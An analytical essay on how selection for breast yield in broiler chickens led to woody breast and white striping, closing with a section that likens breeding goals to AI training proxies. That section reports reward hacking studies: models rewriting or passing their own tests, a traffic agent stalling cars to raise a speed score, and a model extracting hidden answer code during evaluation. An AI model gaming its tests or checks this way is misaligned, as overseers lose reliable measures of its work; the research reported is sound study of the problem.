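Wilson anticipated the oxygen explanation for woody breast in his first step, but his last step was nearly the opposite of what happened, at least for that defect. Processors at the time had trouble with turkey products that crumbled, and he was trying to explain that problem.

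Sosnicki and Wilson came closer to describing woody breast the following year. In the breast muscles of turkeys old enough for slaughter, they reported dying fibers, immune cells, and a strong growth of fat and connective tissue. They also noted that other researchers had linked tough turkey breast to large fibers and fiber defects. Later descriptions of woody breast included all of these features. But Sosnicki and Wilson pointed out that nobody had tested whether the muscle damage changed the meat, so processors had no reason to expect hard fillets from it.

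Their evidence on blood supply was also incomplete. Normal areas of turkey breast had 839 capillaries per square millimeter, and damaged areas had 457, but dead fibers and scar tissue could be the cause of this difference as easily as the result. Zampiga and colleagues describe a comparison of two fast-growing and two slow-growing turkey lines, in which the fast-growing birds had thicker fibers but as many capillaries for the amount of muscle.

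Wilson ended his 1990 review by saying that focal myopathy might matter most as a "warning of problems to come" if selection for rapid growth continued unchanged. He thought the damage he saw in raw muscle might lead to more extensive problems in processed meat. Because a change in selection takes years to have an effect, he advised breeders to start early and to look for diets that would limit the damage in the meantime. Sosnicki and Wilson also argued that breeders might need a more complex selection strategy that kept the muscles in good physiological condition. They were more cautious about the cause, and wrote that it remained to be seen whether selection caused focal myopathy.

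Turkeys turned out differently from broilers. Zampiga's group examined 100 breasts from each of two commercial turkey hybrids at 140 days of age. Only 1 percent had no white stripes, and severe striping affected 46 percent of one hybrid and 60 percent of the other, but woody breast was negligible in both. The stripes also seem to harm the meat less than in chickens, according to *Current Status of Poultry Meat Abnormalities* (Baldi, Soglia and Petracci, 2020). If Wilson had used his turkey data to predict hard fillets, the prediction would have been wrong for turkeys for at least 30 years.

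### Warnings about broilers

Evidence from chickens accumulated from the late 1990s on. In *Comparison of skeletal-muscle characteristics in chicken bred for meat or egg-production* (1998), Soike and Bergmann found that meat-type chickens had a higher percentage of white muscle fibers than layers, and so less capacity to use oxygen. The result was similar at equal age and at roughly equal weight, so size is unlikely to explain it.

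However, they examined the inner breast muscle. The outer muscle consists almost entirely of white fibers even in birds not selected for meat, so the same change could only be small there. Researchers who compared fast- and slow-growing chickens in 1995 had found more and larger fibers in the fast-growing line, but similar fiber types in both lines.

Around 2000, meat scientists were predicting that faster growth would lead to paler, tougher meat that held less water. Part of their reasoning was that muscle can gain protein faster by making more of it or by breaking down less. Suppose a fiber makes 10 units of protein a day and breaks down 6, for a gain of 4. If 10 units is the most it can make, it can gain 5 only by breaking down 5. Some researchers thought modern broilers were already close to the limit on how much protein their muscle could make. Protein breakdown also makes meat tender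 after slaughter, so a bird that breaks down less protein should have tougher meat.

The scientists correctly predicted several symptoms of woody breast, including pale, tough meat that loses water, but for the wrong reason. They expected these faults to develop mainly after death, as the muscle stiffened and aged, whereas woody breast is already hard in the living bird. The idea of a limit was also not a prediction of disease, because birds that reach a limit might just stop growing faster.

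The most specific warning about broilers came in July 2003, in a one-page abstract for the annual meeting of the Poultry Science Association in Wisconsin. *Differences in skeletal muscle fibre growth in broiler and layer* (2003) suggested that selection for breast yield had enlarged breast fibers out of proportion to leg fibers. It added that this enlargement might make broilers prone to muscle disease with no outside cause.

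By 2006, researchers with support from the breeding company Cobb-Vantress had observed damage to the broiler's breast muscle, which had previously been only a suspected risk. They compared broilers, a female great-grandparent line and layers from 5 to 25 weeks of age. At 25 weeks, fibers in the outer breast muscle averaged 65.9 micrometers across in broilers and 38.1 in layers, making the broiler fibers about three times as large in cross-section. Blood enzymes and microscope samples indicated more muscle damage in the broilers and the great-grandparent line than in the layers. The researchers suggested that large fibers and too few capillaries were putting the muscle under stress.

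The next results were less clear. MacRae, Mahon and colleagues (2007), in *A comparison of breast muscle characteristics in three broiler great-grandparent lines*, wrote of a "gross overdevelopment" of the breast muscle, but their data did not tie damage to breast size:

| | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 2.3 kg | 2.3 kg | 2.7 kg |
| Breast yield as measured in this study | 6.9% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
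| Breast fillet weight | 169 g | 207 g | 235 g |
| Creatine kinase, units per liter | 1,368 | 995 | 982 |

The line with the smallest breast had nearly 40 percent more creatine kinase than the others, and the muscles of all three lines looked alike under the microscope. Average fiber size did not differ either, so the larger breasts must have contained more fibers. MacRae and colleagues proposed that selecting for more fibers might allow further growth and reduce the damage. A breeder who read this in 2007 could reasonably have concluded that a larger breast was safe if it had enough fibers.

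### Why genetic theory predicts unwelcome surprises

Genetics also gives a reason to expect harm, even without examining any muscle. Many harmful gene variants are recessive, so they do damage only in an animal that inherits two copies. While such a variant is rare, its effects seldom appear. If it makes up 1 percent of all copies of the gene in a randomly mating population, an animal's chance of inheriting two is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

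Suppose a harmful genetic variant lies close to one that increases breast yield, so that selection for yield spreads both. If the harmful variant reaches a frequency of 50 percent, one bird in four has two copies. Selection for growth or feed efficiency can also spread harmful variants elsewhere in the genome, as can natural selection for birds suited to crowded barns. A breeder who selects strongly for production should therefore expect some unplanned changes, most of them bad.

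A geneticist published this argument in 2014, when woody breast was already well known, so it does not count as a forecast. But the underlying concern was older. By 1998, researchers had collected more than 100 references on harmful side effects of selection in broilers, pigs and dairy cattle, and they warned that faster genetic progress could make these effects worse. The European Commission later asked for a scientific opinion on the subject, which the European Food Safety Authority published in July 2010 as *Genetic selection of broilers*.

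The theory cannot predict which part of the animal will suffer. *Breeding for better welfare* traces two major problems to selection for growth, efficiency and meat yield. Young broilers have poor health, and their parents go hungry because farmers restrict their feed to keep them healthy. Nobody could have predicted either problem from the theory alone.

The theory implied that some kind of harm was likely. But there is no good evidence that woody breast arose in the way the theory describes, because nobody has traced the defect to a recessive variant.

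### How precise were the warnings?

A prediction that selection will cause some harm is easy to get right, because almost any new disease confirms it. Naming the breast muscle is riskier, and naming a particular defect and a date is riskier still. Sorted by what they specified, the warnings before 2010 look like this:

| Prediction | Who made it | What a breeder still did not know |
|---|---|---|
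| Selection for production will harm the animals somehow | Researchers who reviewed side effects in livestock, by 1998 | Which organ would suffer, and how badly |
| Fast growth or a large breast will damage the breast muscle | Wilson and Sosnicki and Wilson for turkeys; *Differences in skeletal muscle fibre growth in broiler and layer* for broilers | How much damage a bird could have before its meat suffered |
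| Hard or striped fillets will become common by a given date | None of the researchers discussed here | – |

Researchers had foreseen damage to the breast muscle, but not woody breast or white striping as product defects. A muscle can contain dying fibers and still look and feel normal, as researchers assumed in most early reports. Nobody had worked out how many fibers would have to die, or how much collagen would have to replace them, before a worker handling the fillet could feel the difference.

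A forecast with a date would have required a measure of hardness or striping, several years of records, and the heritabilities and genetic correlations that Bailey and colleagues first published in 2015. Without those, nobody could calculate how much worse the defects would become with each generation of selection.

### Could breeders have acted on them?

These warnings are easy to overrate now that woody breast is common. Anyone who searches old papers for signs of it will notice the warnings that seem right and pass over the rest. Suppose researchers issued 30 warnings about different harms and 3 came true. A reader who looks up only those 3 will overestimate the researchers' foresight, but a breeder at the time had to decide what to do about all 30. No one seems to have counted how many warnings about broilers proved wrong, so their success rate is unknown.

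Breeders also had reason to think they could deal with problems as they arose, since they had already reduced deep pectoral myopathy. Poultry World's *Genetic selection of poultry needs constant attention* reports that a review by Doug Korver of the University of Alberta found that the industry had overcome many of the metabolic problems that selection had caused. Some of those problems may have receded because breeders heeded warnings about them, so the improvement doesn't show that the warnings were false alarms.

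The lack of a threshold is a stronger defense. Wilson showed that creatine kinase rose with weight but not what level would mean unsaleable meat. Later figures suggest that a threshold would have been hard to set. MacRae and colleagues measured about 1,000 to 1,400 units per liter in their three lines, whereas Kawasaki's team found about 10,000 in 20-day-old broilers whose breasts still felt normal. The birds and laboratories were different, so the gap may have little to do with health. But a company that based its limit on MacRae's readings could have rejected every bird in Kawasaki's study.

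These objections are good reasons not to have overhauled a breeding program in 1990 or 2003, but weaker reasons not to have looked for the damage. Wilson had named a muscle and a blood test, and had explained why starting late would be harmful. Without knowing the cause or final form of the defect, a company could have felt and graded fillets from the relatives of its pedigree birds every year and checked whether the scores rose with breast yield. Finding even mild hardening in a pedigree line would have been useful, since a bird's genes take about four years to reach the farm.

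## Why did breeding programs not prevent a defect that cost the industry money?

A breeding company can let a defect spread because it did not predict it, missed the first cases, or noticed them and decided that prevention would cost too much. It is easy to excuse companies for not predicting these defects, since even the researchers who warned of muscle damage did not forecast hard or striped fillets. The companies would have less excuse for missing the first cases, because they were already cutting up relatives of their pedigree birds to weigh the breast meat.

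### Breeders recorded other defects

Aviagen added woody breast, white striping and spaghetti meat to its breeding goal in 2012. This was quick by the industry's standards, because reports from processing plants had been increasing only since about 2010. Before 2012, the company gave no weight to a hard or striped breast in its ranking, although deep pectoral myopathy, an older defect of the inner fillet, had been in the breeding goal "for many years".

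The company's records fit this date. Bailey and colleagues analyzed four years of its data for their 2015 paper. All 49,071 slaughtered birds from the high-yield line had a record for deep pectoral myopathy, but only 85 percent had one for woody breast and 87 percent for white striping. The percentages were almost the same for the other line. Scoring for the two newer defects may have started some months into the period, although the missing scores could also be scattered through it.

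White striping shows only after slaughter, but breeders were already slaughtering some of each candidate's brothers and sisters to measure breast yield, and could have graded those carcasses for stripes. The accuracy of a prediction from siblings is the correlation between a bird's predicted and true breeding values. For n full siblings it is:

accuracy = ½ × h × √(n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × h² ÷ 2])

With a heritability of 0.25, Aviagen's 2020 estimate for white striping, a score from the breeding candidate itself would have an accuracy of 0.50, the square root of the heritability. Scores from five slaughtered siblings would have an accuracy of 0.46, and scores from ten would have an accuracy of 0.54. Sibling scores are accurate enough to choose between families, although they cannot distinguish birds within a family.

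Cobb gives no date for its own change. The best evidence of its earlier practice is *Breeding For Meat Quality And High Yield Products*, an undated article, probably from 2007, by Lubritz, one of its geneticists. Cobb estimated breast yield in live birds with ultrasound and dissected other birds. It stopped breeding from families with many cases of deep pectoral myopathy or of pale, soft, watery meat. It also had more than 3,500 records of fillet dimensions, because fast food chains wanted fillets of a fixed size. Lubritz wrote that breast yield had risen largely because the pectoralis major had become thicker, but he mentioned neither hard fillets nor stripes.

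Research on meat quality was reassuring at the time. In *Chicken meat quality* (2008), Le Bihan-Duval, Debut and colleagues studied 605 birds from a commercial line of the breeding company Hubbard, slaughtered at six weeks and about 2.1 kg. They measured the meat's acidity, color and water loss, and the force needed to cut it after cooking. They found "no genetic conflict" between meat quality and quantity. Birds with genes for a heavier breast even tended to have meat that lost less water in cooking (a genetic correlation of −0.80) and was easier to cut (−0.60).

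The team recommended selecting on the meat's final pH because less acidic meat usually holds water better, but woody breast is an exception. In *Analysis and Characterization of the Volatile Flavor Compounds*, Dinh, Hessler and colleagues made patties from normal and severely woody fillets. The woody patties were less acidic (pH 6.05 versus 5.94) but lost 31 percent of their weight in cooking, compared with 23 percent for the normal ones. A breeder who relied on pH could therefore have scored a woody fillet as good meat.

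The best documented of the possible explanations is that breeders lacked records of woody breast, though not because it was hard to measure. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) describes how livestock breeders have favored traits that are easy to record over those that are difficult or expensive. But a trained person can detect woody breast by touch alone, and Aviagen had already taken on much harder measurements. According to Neeteson and colleagues, it began using a handheld X-ray device to find a leg bone defect in 1989 and measuring blood oxygen in 1991. The company developed tests for problems it knew about, and it did not yet know about woody breast.

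### Few cases at first, then many

A defect that appears only past a threshold can spread for years before many birds have it. Suppose selection for yield raises the liability to woody breast by 0.056 standard deviations per generation, the illustrative rate from the correlated-response formula. Suppose also that the average bird starts 3 standard deviations below the threshold. Aviagen's lines went through six generations in four years, which allows a rough conversion into years:

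| Generation | Years | Distance to threshold | Birds affected | Cases in 500 carcasses | Cases in 8,000 carcasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.1% | 0.7 | 11 |
| 10 | 7 | 2.44 | 0.7% | 4 | 59 |
| 20 | 13 | 1.88 | 3.0% | 15 | 240 |
| 30 | 20 | 1.32 | 9.3% | 47 | 750 |
| 40 | 27 | 0.76 | 22% | 112 | 1,790 |

Each generation of selection raises the liability by the same amount. The first generation adds only 0.03 percentage points to the share of affected birds, while the forty-first adds 1.7 points because far more birds are then close to the threshold.

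A breeder who examined 500 carcasses per generation would have about an even chance of finding no cases at the start. Ten generations later, the same sample would contain about four cases, which the breeder could attribute to bad luck or rough handling. A larger program would have less excuse for missing the increase. Aviagen's data for the 2015 paper came from about 8,200 carcasses per generation in the high-yield line. In a sample of that size, an increase from 11 cases to 59 would be obvious to anyone keeping count.

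The calculation assumes that liability follows a normal curve with a constant spread, that selection for yield continues at the same strength, and that nobody selects against the defect. It also assumes that the birds' age, weight, feed and housing never change. The starting distance of 3 is arbitrary, and the timing depends heavily on how fast liability rises. After 40 generations, 3 percent of birds would be affected if liability rose half as fast, and 93 percent if it rose twice as fast.

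These numbers therefore cannot show when the real increase happened. They do show that steady selection can produce a defect that seems to appear suddenly, as woody breast did around 2010. A rapid change in slaughter weight could produce the same pattern, and without graded fillets from the 1990s, nobody can tell the two explanations apart.

Measuring the firmness of every fillet would have given an earlier warning than counting hard ones. In the example, the average liability rises by 0.56 standard deviations in ten generations. If the breeder measured 500 fillets at the start and 500 at the end, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.06. Even if firmness reflected liability half as strongly, the change would be more than four times the standard error. The breeder would also need an unselected flock for comparison, because a new feed or a differently adjusted machine could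 shift the average too. Cobb now measures breast firmness in every bird it considers for breeding, with equipment it developed.

### Customers raised heavier birds than breeders tested

For the 2015 paper, Aviagen weighed its breeding candidates at 32 or 42 days, depending on the line, and slaughtered their siblings at 40 or 47 days, at a weight of about 2.4 to 2.5 kg. Many customers keep their birds longer. In the company's trial of high-generation broilers, reported in Bailey and colleagues' 2020 paper, the birds were slaughtered at 55 or 62 days and weighed 4.3 to 4.6 kg.

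Birds of the same cross are sold at very different weights. Groen Kennisnet's *12.5.3 Broiler breeding program from Cobb (2024)* (2024) lists three American markets for the Cobb 500. Fast food chains buy birds of 1.6 to 1.8 kg, supermarkets sell parts from birds of 3.0 kg, and a growing market for deboned meat uses birds of 3.6 kg. A breeder might therefore find few hard fillets at one weight while a customer finds many at another.

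The threshold makes this difference larger. If two or three more weeks of growth raised the average liability by one standard deviation, a line with 3 percent woody breast at the breeder's slaughter age would have 19 percent on the farm. The size of that shift is hypothetical, but surveys find more of the defects in heavier birds, and the American market has moved toward such birds.

Heavier slaughter weights are therefore a well-supported reason why processors saw more of the defects, but a weaker reason why breeders missed them. By the time of Lubritz's article, Cobb was deboning birds from its pure lines and crosses at various live weights, so its staff were handling heavy fillets. The company also knew that another muscle defect, deep pectoral myopathy, was more common in heavier birds, in males and in higher-yielding crosses, as Lubritz reported.

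Woody breast is also no longer limited to heavy birds. The Ontario survey found severe cases in more than a tenth of fillets from birds about as heavy as the siblings Aviagen slaughtered. It is unknown whether birds of that size already had hard breasts in 2005.

Pedigree farms differ from ordinary ones in hygiene as well as slaughter age. Neeteson and colleagues report genetic correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 between a broiler's live weight on a very clean farm and on a less hygienic one, so the families that grow best in one place are often not the best in the other. For this reason, Aviagen has raised siblings of its pedigree birds in less hygienic conditions since 2000. Cobb built a test facility with controlled temperature, airflow and light to make genetic differences in feed conversion easier to see, according to The Poultry Site's *Customers Benefit in Era of High Grain Prices* (2008).

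Raising pedigree birds in controlled conditions probably did little to hide woody breast, though such conditions can hide weaknesses that appear only under stress. Aviagen's pedigree birds could eat as much as they wanted, which favors the defect, and in Ontario it was more common in flocks with few deaths. If anything, a clean barn with plenty of feed should have made the defect more likely to appear.

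### Breeders sold yield, and processors got the fillets

Breeding companies compete on results that customers can calculate in advance. Lubritz wrote that Cobb raised breast yield by at least 0.3 percent a year in each of its high-yielding products. He claimed that this could bring a customer an extra $35 million in profit over ten years for every million birds slaughtered per week. The Poultry Site's article describes feed conversion as the most important trait in Cobb's selection. Neither calculation included the money that processors lose on hard fillets.

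Michèle Tixier-Boichard, a French geneticist, argued at a 2018 conference that breeding companies were managing demand from poultry producers, who were not aware of the issues (*The limits of genetic potential*, Poultry World, 2018). Producers also have few other breeding companies to buy from. According to a presentation from the American Association of Avian Pathologists, 25 independent companies selected broilers in the 1980s, and two do now.

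This explanation has a serious problem, because Cobb, one of the two main breeders, belongs to a processor. Tyson Foods, a large American chicken company, bought all of Cobb's stock in 1994, according to Cobb's *who we are*, so hard fillets in Tyson's plants cost Cobb's parent company money. Aviagen is separately owned, but it still selected against deep pectoral myopathy, even though processors bore the losses from that defect too.

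If split incentives were the main cause, Cobb's birds should have had less woody breast than Aviagen's. Cobb claimed in a marketing sheet that its Cobb 700 had 0.7 to 1.7 percent fewer woody breasts than its major competitor at three customers. A specialist from outside the company graded 500 fillets of each breed. If these are percentage points, the difference is only about 4 to 9 fillets out of 500 at each customer. The sheet does not give the underlying rates, so readers can't judge whether chance could explain the difference. It does show that a breeder will advertise fewer defects once customers care about them.

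Poor information may have mattered more than ownership. Where shops sell whole chickens, plant workers don't see the breast fillet, and Aviagen considers counting defects there impractical. Plants that debone chickens can send hard fillets to be ground, which recovers some of their value and gives the plants less reason to complain. Neeteson and colleagues cite a proposal that would require slaughterhouses or farms to collect and publish welfare data. The proposal was not specifically about woody breast, but a similar record of fillet defects would have shown breeders a trend before customers complained.

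The four-year delay before changes in selection reach farms is a much better supported explanation than a conflict of interest. Aviagen began accounting for the defect in its selection in 2012, but the change could not reach most farms before about 2016. Until then, farms received birds from selection that had ignored the defect.

In the threshold example, the pedigree line is four years, or six generations, ahead of the broilers on farms. If processors complain when 3 percent of broilers are affected, the rate in the pedigree line is already about 6 percent. Broilers on farms will reach that rate even if the breeder stops the increase on the day of the first complaint. But a breeder who examines pedigree birds can see the problem four years before customers do, so the delay explains why correction was slow without explaining why nobody examined those birds for the defect.

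### Was the loss small enough to accept?

Processors probably gained more from larger breasts than they lost to downgraded fillets. For illustration, if breast yield rises by 1.2 percent a year in relative terms, a bird of the same weight has about 13 percent more breast meat after ten years. If 5 percent of fillets then lose half their value, the breast meat loses 2.5 percent of its total value but is still worth about 10 percent more than it was ten years earlier, at constant prices.

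The assumed rate of 1.2 percent a year is realistic. It is half the average two-year gain in Aviagen's high-generation trial, and it roughly matches Cobb's 0.3 percent a year if that figure means percentage points of live weight and the breast makes up a quarter of the bird. However, Bailey and colleagues report a gain of only 1.02 percent over two years in the Aviagen trial, which does not match the results for the individual hatches. At that rate, ten years of selection would add about 5 percent.

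At the higher rate, processors would have to downgrade about 23 percent of fillets before the loss canceled the gain. At the lower rate, 10 percent would be enough, and Italian plants sometimes reach that level with birds over 3 kg. The comparison also assumes that extra breast meat sells at the old price. If every producer has more of it, the price may fall, and shoppers then receive much of the benefit.

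Cobb claims an extra $35 million from a million birds a week over ten years, or about 7 cents per bird. A 2.5 percent loss in the value of breast meat would cancel that gain only if each bird's breast meat was worth about $2.70, or $4.50 per kilogram for a 600-gram breast. Cobb sells high-yielding birds, so its claim may overstate the gain.

These figures can explain why the industry kept selecting for yield, but not why it failed to select against woody breast at the same time. Breeders could have done so without giving up all of the extra yield. Bailey and colleagues reported that 46.4 percent of birds in Aviagen's high-yield line combined high genetic potential for yield with a below-average breeding value for woody breast.

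How much yield a breeder would have to give up to keep the liability to woody breast constant depends on the genetic correlation between the two traits and on how well the breeder can predict them. The table uses the same 1.2 percent a year, with heritabilities of 0.40 for yield and 0.10 for woody breast. It assumes no correlation between the measurements of the two traits, which is close to what Aviagen found in 2015.

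| Genetic correlation | What the breeder knows about each candidate | Progress in yield given up | Breast meat forgone after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Its exact breeding values | 2% | 0.3% |
| 0.20 | One measurement of each trait | 11% | 1.5% |
| 0.41 | Its exact breeding values | 9% | 1.2% |
| 0.41 | One measurement of each trait | 36% | 4.7% |

(The last column is a percentage of the breast meat at the start.)

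In three of the four cases, prevention costs less than the 2.5 percent loss from downgraded fillets. Real programs fall between the two levels of knowledge because they combine a bird's own measurements with those of many relatives. Recording the defect also costs money, and the breeder would have had to start before the loss existed. Still, the industry as a whole could probably have afforded to prevent woody breast unless the correlation was near the top of Aviagen's range.

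Selecting against woody breast could have been less attractive to a single breeder. A customer comparing two strains in 2005 would have noticed a difference of 1 or 2 percent in breast meat but not a defect that was still rare. A company that kept woody breast from increasing would have looked slightly worse until the defect became a problem in its rival's birds. This incentive problem is more plausible than separate ownership because it also applies to Cobb.

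### When did ignorance become a choice?

Breeders seem to have failed to prevent woody breast before about 2010 mainly because they did not detect it. No published record shows that a breeder found hard fillets in its lines and decided to tolerate them, although companies would have had little reason to publish such a decision. Aviagen and Cobb both selected against deep pectoral myopathy, a muscle defect they did recognize, which is evidence against deliberate neglect.

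White striping is more likely to have been accepted early on. It was already common in heavy American birds around 2008, and the stripes are easy to see on a skinned fillet. Aviagen's handbook still describes most striped fillets as normally usable. People who saw the stripes may not have considered them a defect worth including in the breeding goal.

Since 2012, breeding companies have partly chosen the level of woody breast. In Aviagen's high-generation trial, it fell by about 10 percent a year while breast yield also rose. Aviagen could have aimed for a faster decline and a smaller gain in yield. Cobb reports that woody breast fell by more than 28 percent in one heavy line in 18 months, or about 20 percent a year.

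The two rates are not directly comparable. Cobb's figure describes a breeding line that the company chose to report, while Aviagen's describes broilers, and Cobb does not give the change in yield. But if Cobb's figure is accurate, a company that gives the defect enough weight in selection can reduce it faster than Aviagen did in its trial. Neither company publishes how much weight it gives woody breast relative to yield. Those weights, and any dissection notes from before 2012, would show how much of the defect the breeders overlooked and how much they accepted.

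## What does the case suggest about optimizing AI systems?

A breeding goal is a score that stands for what a company wants from its chickens. Until 2012, Aviagen's score gave no weight to hard or striped fillets. AI developers also train their systems to raise a score, or "proxy", that stands for what they want. They can leave things out of it too, so the history of woody breast may be useful to them where training works like breeding.

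Few published works compare broiler breeding with AI training, and none seems to compare woody breast with it, so the comparison made here is untested. Some forum posts discuss selective breeding as an analogy for AI, and at least one argues that natural selection is a better one. *The Darwinian Honeymoon*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions that people bred chickens to unhealthy sizes, but it compares chickens to humans living alongside AI, not breeding to training. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI agents that multiply or die out depending on their behavior, but it starts from evolutionary economics rather than livestock.

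### How an AI system learns to raise a score

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its predictions depend on millions or billions of numbers called parameters. Developers first adjust these until the model imitates existing text well, then adjust them further to raise a score.

To score an AI system's answers, developers may ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second program, a reward model, to predict those preferences. For tasks such as programming, they can run automatic tests instead. Either score can be wrong, because people may prefer a confident answer that is false, and a program can pass its tests without solving the problem. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score by exploiting such a flaw.

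In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely. These steps repeat many times. Best-of-n sampling is simpler and doesn't change the parameters. The model writes n answers to a question, and the developer uses the one with the highest score.

Best-of-n sampling is like picking the best of ten roosters but never breeding from him. Reinforcement learning is closer to a breeding program, because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

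### Quality can rise and then fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far developers can optimize against a reward model before its scores become misleading. The researchers used language models from the GPT-3 series, which are now long out of date. Because human judgments are expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. The researchers treated its scores as the truth and used them to train smaller reward models. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

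The small models' scores kept rising, while true quality rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, this formula fit the results:

R = d(a − bd)

- R is true quality, measured from the starting model's average.
- d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the chosen answers differ from those the starting model usually gives. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n.
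- a is how fast quality improves at first.
- b is how strongly further optimization works against that improvement.

The formula expands to R = ad − bd². Its slope, a − 2bd, reaches zero at d = a/(2b). Quality peaks at that point and declines beyond it.

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25 (both invented). The peak is at d = 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, where R = 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1:

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True quality (R) |
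|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 10. The team settled on the real formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

One question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, a small reward model gave its highest score to a sponge, which is correct. Among 100, it gave its highest score to a description of a tornado. The small model's score rose from 0.23 for the sponge to 0.90 for the tornado, while the large model's fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The large model's scores were also imperfect, since it scored a later answer about a pothole above the sponge.

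Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula, R = d(a − b ln d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

Random error in the score cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the score is true quality plus random error, and both follow a normal curve, the expected gain in quality is a fixed fraction of the gain in score:

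fraction = variance of true quality ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of error)

This fraction has the same form as heritability. A low value slows progress but never reverses it.

Raising a score further can lower quality when the score stops tracking quality outside the range in which people checked it. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after answers have become too long. Woody breast fits this pattern better than it fits random error. For decades a thicker breast was worth more, and the damage became a commercial problem only after breasts had grown very large.

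However, true quality fell in the experiment, whereas processors probably still gain more from larger breasts than they lose on downgraded fillets. By that measure, broiler breeding has not passed its peak. It could have if the birds' welfare also counts, but nobody has measured how much woody breast contributes to their suffering.

Developers can delay the peak by training the reward model on more comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the highest achievable quality grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Over the range tested, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, that square root rises by only 40 percent. More data also helps only if it covers the right qualities, because better measurements of breast yield would not have shown a breeder which fillets were hard.

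### What happens when a goal is missing

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed scores for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic and playing an Atari game. They trained systems of different sizes on each score and checked how well the systems did on the true goal.

In one traffic task, an AI system controlled some cars that had to merge onto a highway. The true goal was short commutes, but the system was scored on the average speed of all cars. Smaller systems merged their cars, which slowed the others a little, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because most of the cars were already on the highway and could move faster, but the stopped cars made the average commute longer.

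True performance fell in larger systems for five of the nine scores, and in four of those cases the fall was abrupt:

| Flaw in the score | Scores tested | True performance fell |
|---|---|---|
| Right goals, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| A goal replaced or left out | 4 | 3 |
| Right measure, but only in part of the area | 1 | 1 |

Woody breast mainly belongs in the second row because breeders left it out of their goal. It also partly fits the third, because Aviagen slaughtered its test birds at lighter weights than many customers did. The table suggests that leaving out a goal is worse than weighting it badly, but each row has only four scores, so the difference could easily be chance.

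The count also depends on what the researchers varied. One Atari score gave too little weight to smooth movement, and they list it as harmless because true performance did not fall in larger systems. But when they trained a system for longer on what seems to be the same score, true performance rose and then fell.

### Do the failures come late?

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tracked reward hacking in language models as they learned to program. The models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed. They then solved problems honestly for a while, before they tried again to rewrite the tests and succeeded. A developer who checked only during the honest phase would have concluded that the reward hacking had stopped.

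However, models do not always learn to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that only 2 of 8 models did so during ordinary reinforcement learning. When researchers first trained resistant models on data that included examples of cheating, the models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but they learned to within 100 steps.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collects 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one version, a model could earn full reward by passing a test it wrote itself. The researchers recorded the first training step at which at least half of the answers cheated. Models that cheated more before training did not always reach that point sooner, and repeated runs with the same settings reached it at different steps.

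The timing was still partly predictable. A simple simulation fitted to ten runs of a small model predicted the typical onset in a larger model under new settings with an average error of 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for an estimate based on five real runs of the larger model.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes leading models that scored well on simple tasks but did poorly on hidden safety goals, even before any training on those tasks. Reinforcement learning did not correct this, and it may even make cheating more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares closely related models on identical tasks and finds substantially more cheating in those trained with reinforcement learning.

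Cheating can also make a finished model hard to measure. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

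Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how cheating was counted. Counting it as failure, as METR normally does, gave 11.3 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent range of 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considers none of these numbers robust. Similarly, the results of white striping surveys depend heavily on whether mild cases count.

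The studies differ on when the failure appears:

| Work | When the failure appeared |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | After an initial improvement |
| Pan and colleagues | In larger systems, often abruptly; in one game, later in training |
| *From Rebound to Remedy* | Early but without success, then again later |
| *Countdown-Code* | During training in 2 of 8 models; within 100 steps after exposure to examples |
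| Deng and colleagues | At a step that varied with the settings and between repeated runs |
| *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* | Before any training on the task |
| METR | Unknown, because the model was already finished |

Early success is therefore weak evidence of later safety, but this does not mean that AI systems generally behave well until late in training.

### Where breeding and training are alike

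The closest parallel is that both breeding and AI training can affect traits that nobody is measuring. Selection for breast yield can change the risk of woody breast through shared genes, and rewarding an AI system for one behavior can change others. Deng and colleagues estimated that rewarding cheating on certain programming problems made cheating more likely on others. This effect is analogous to a genetic correlation, and estimating it likewise requires data on both behaviors.

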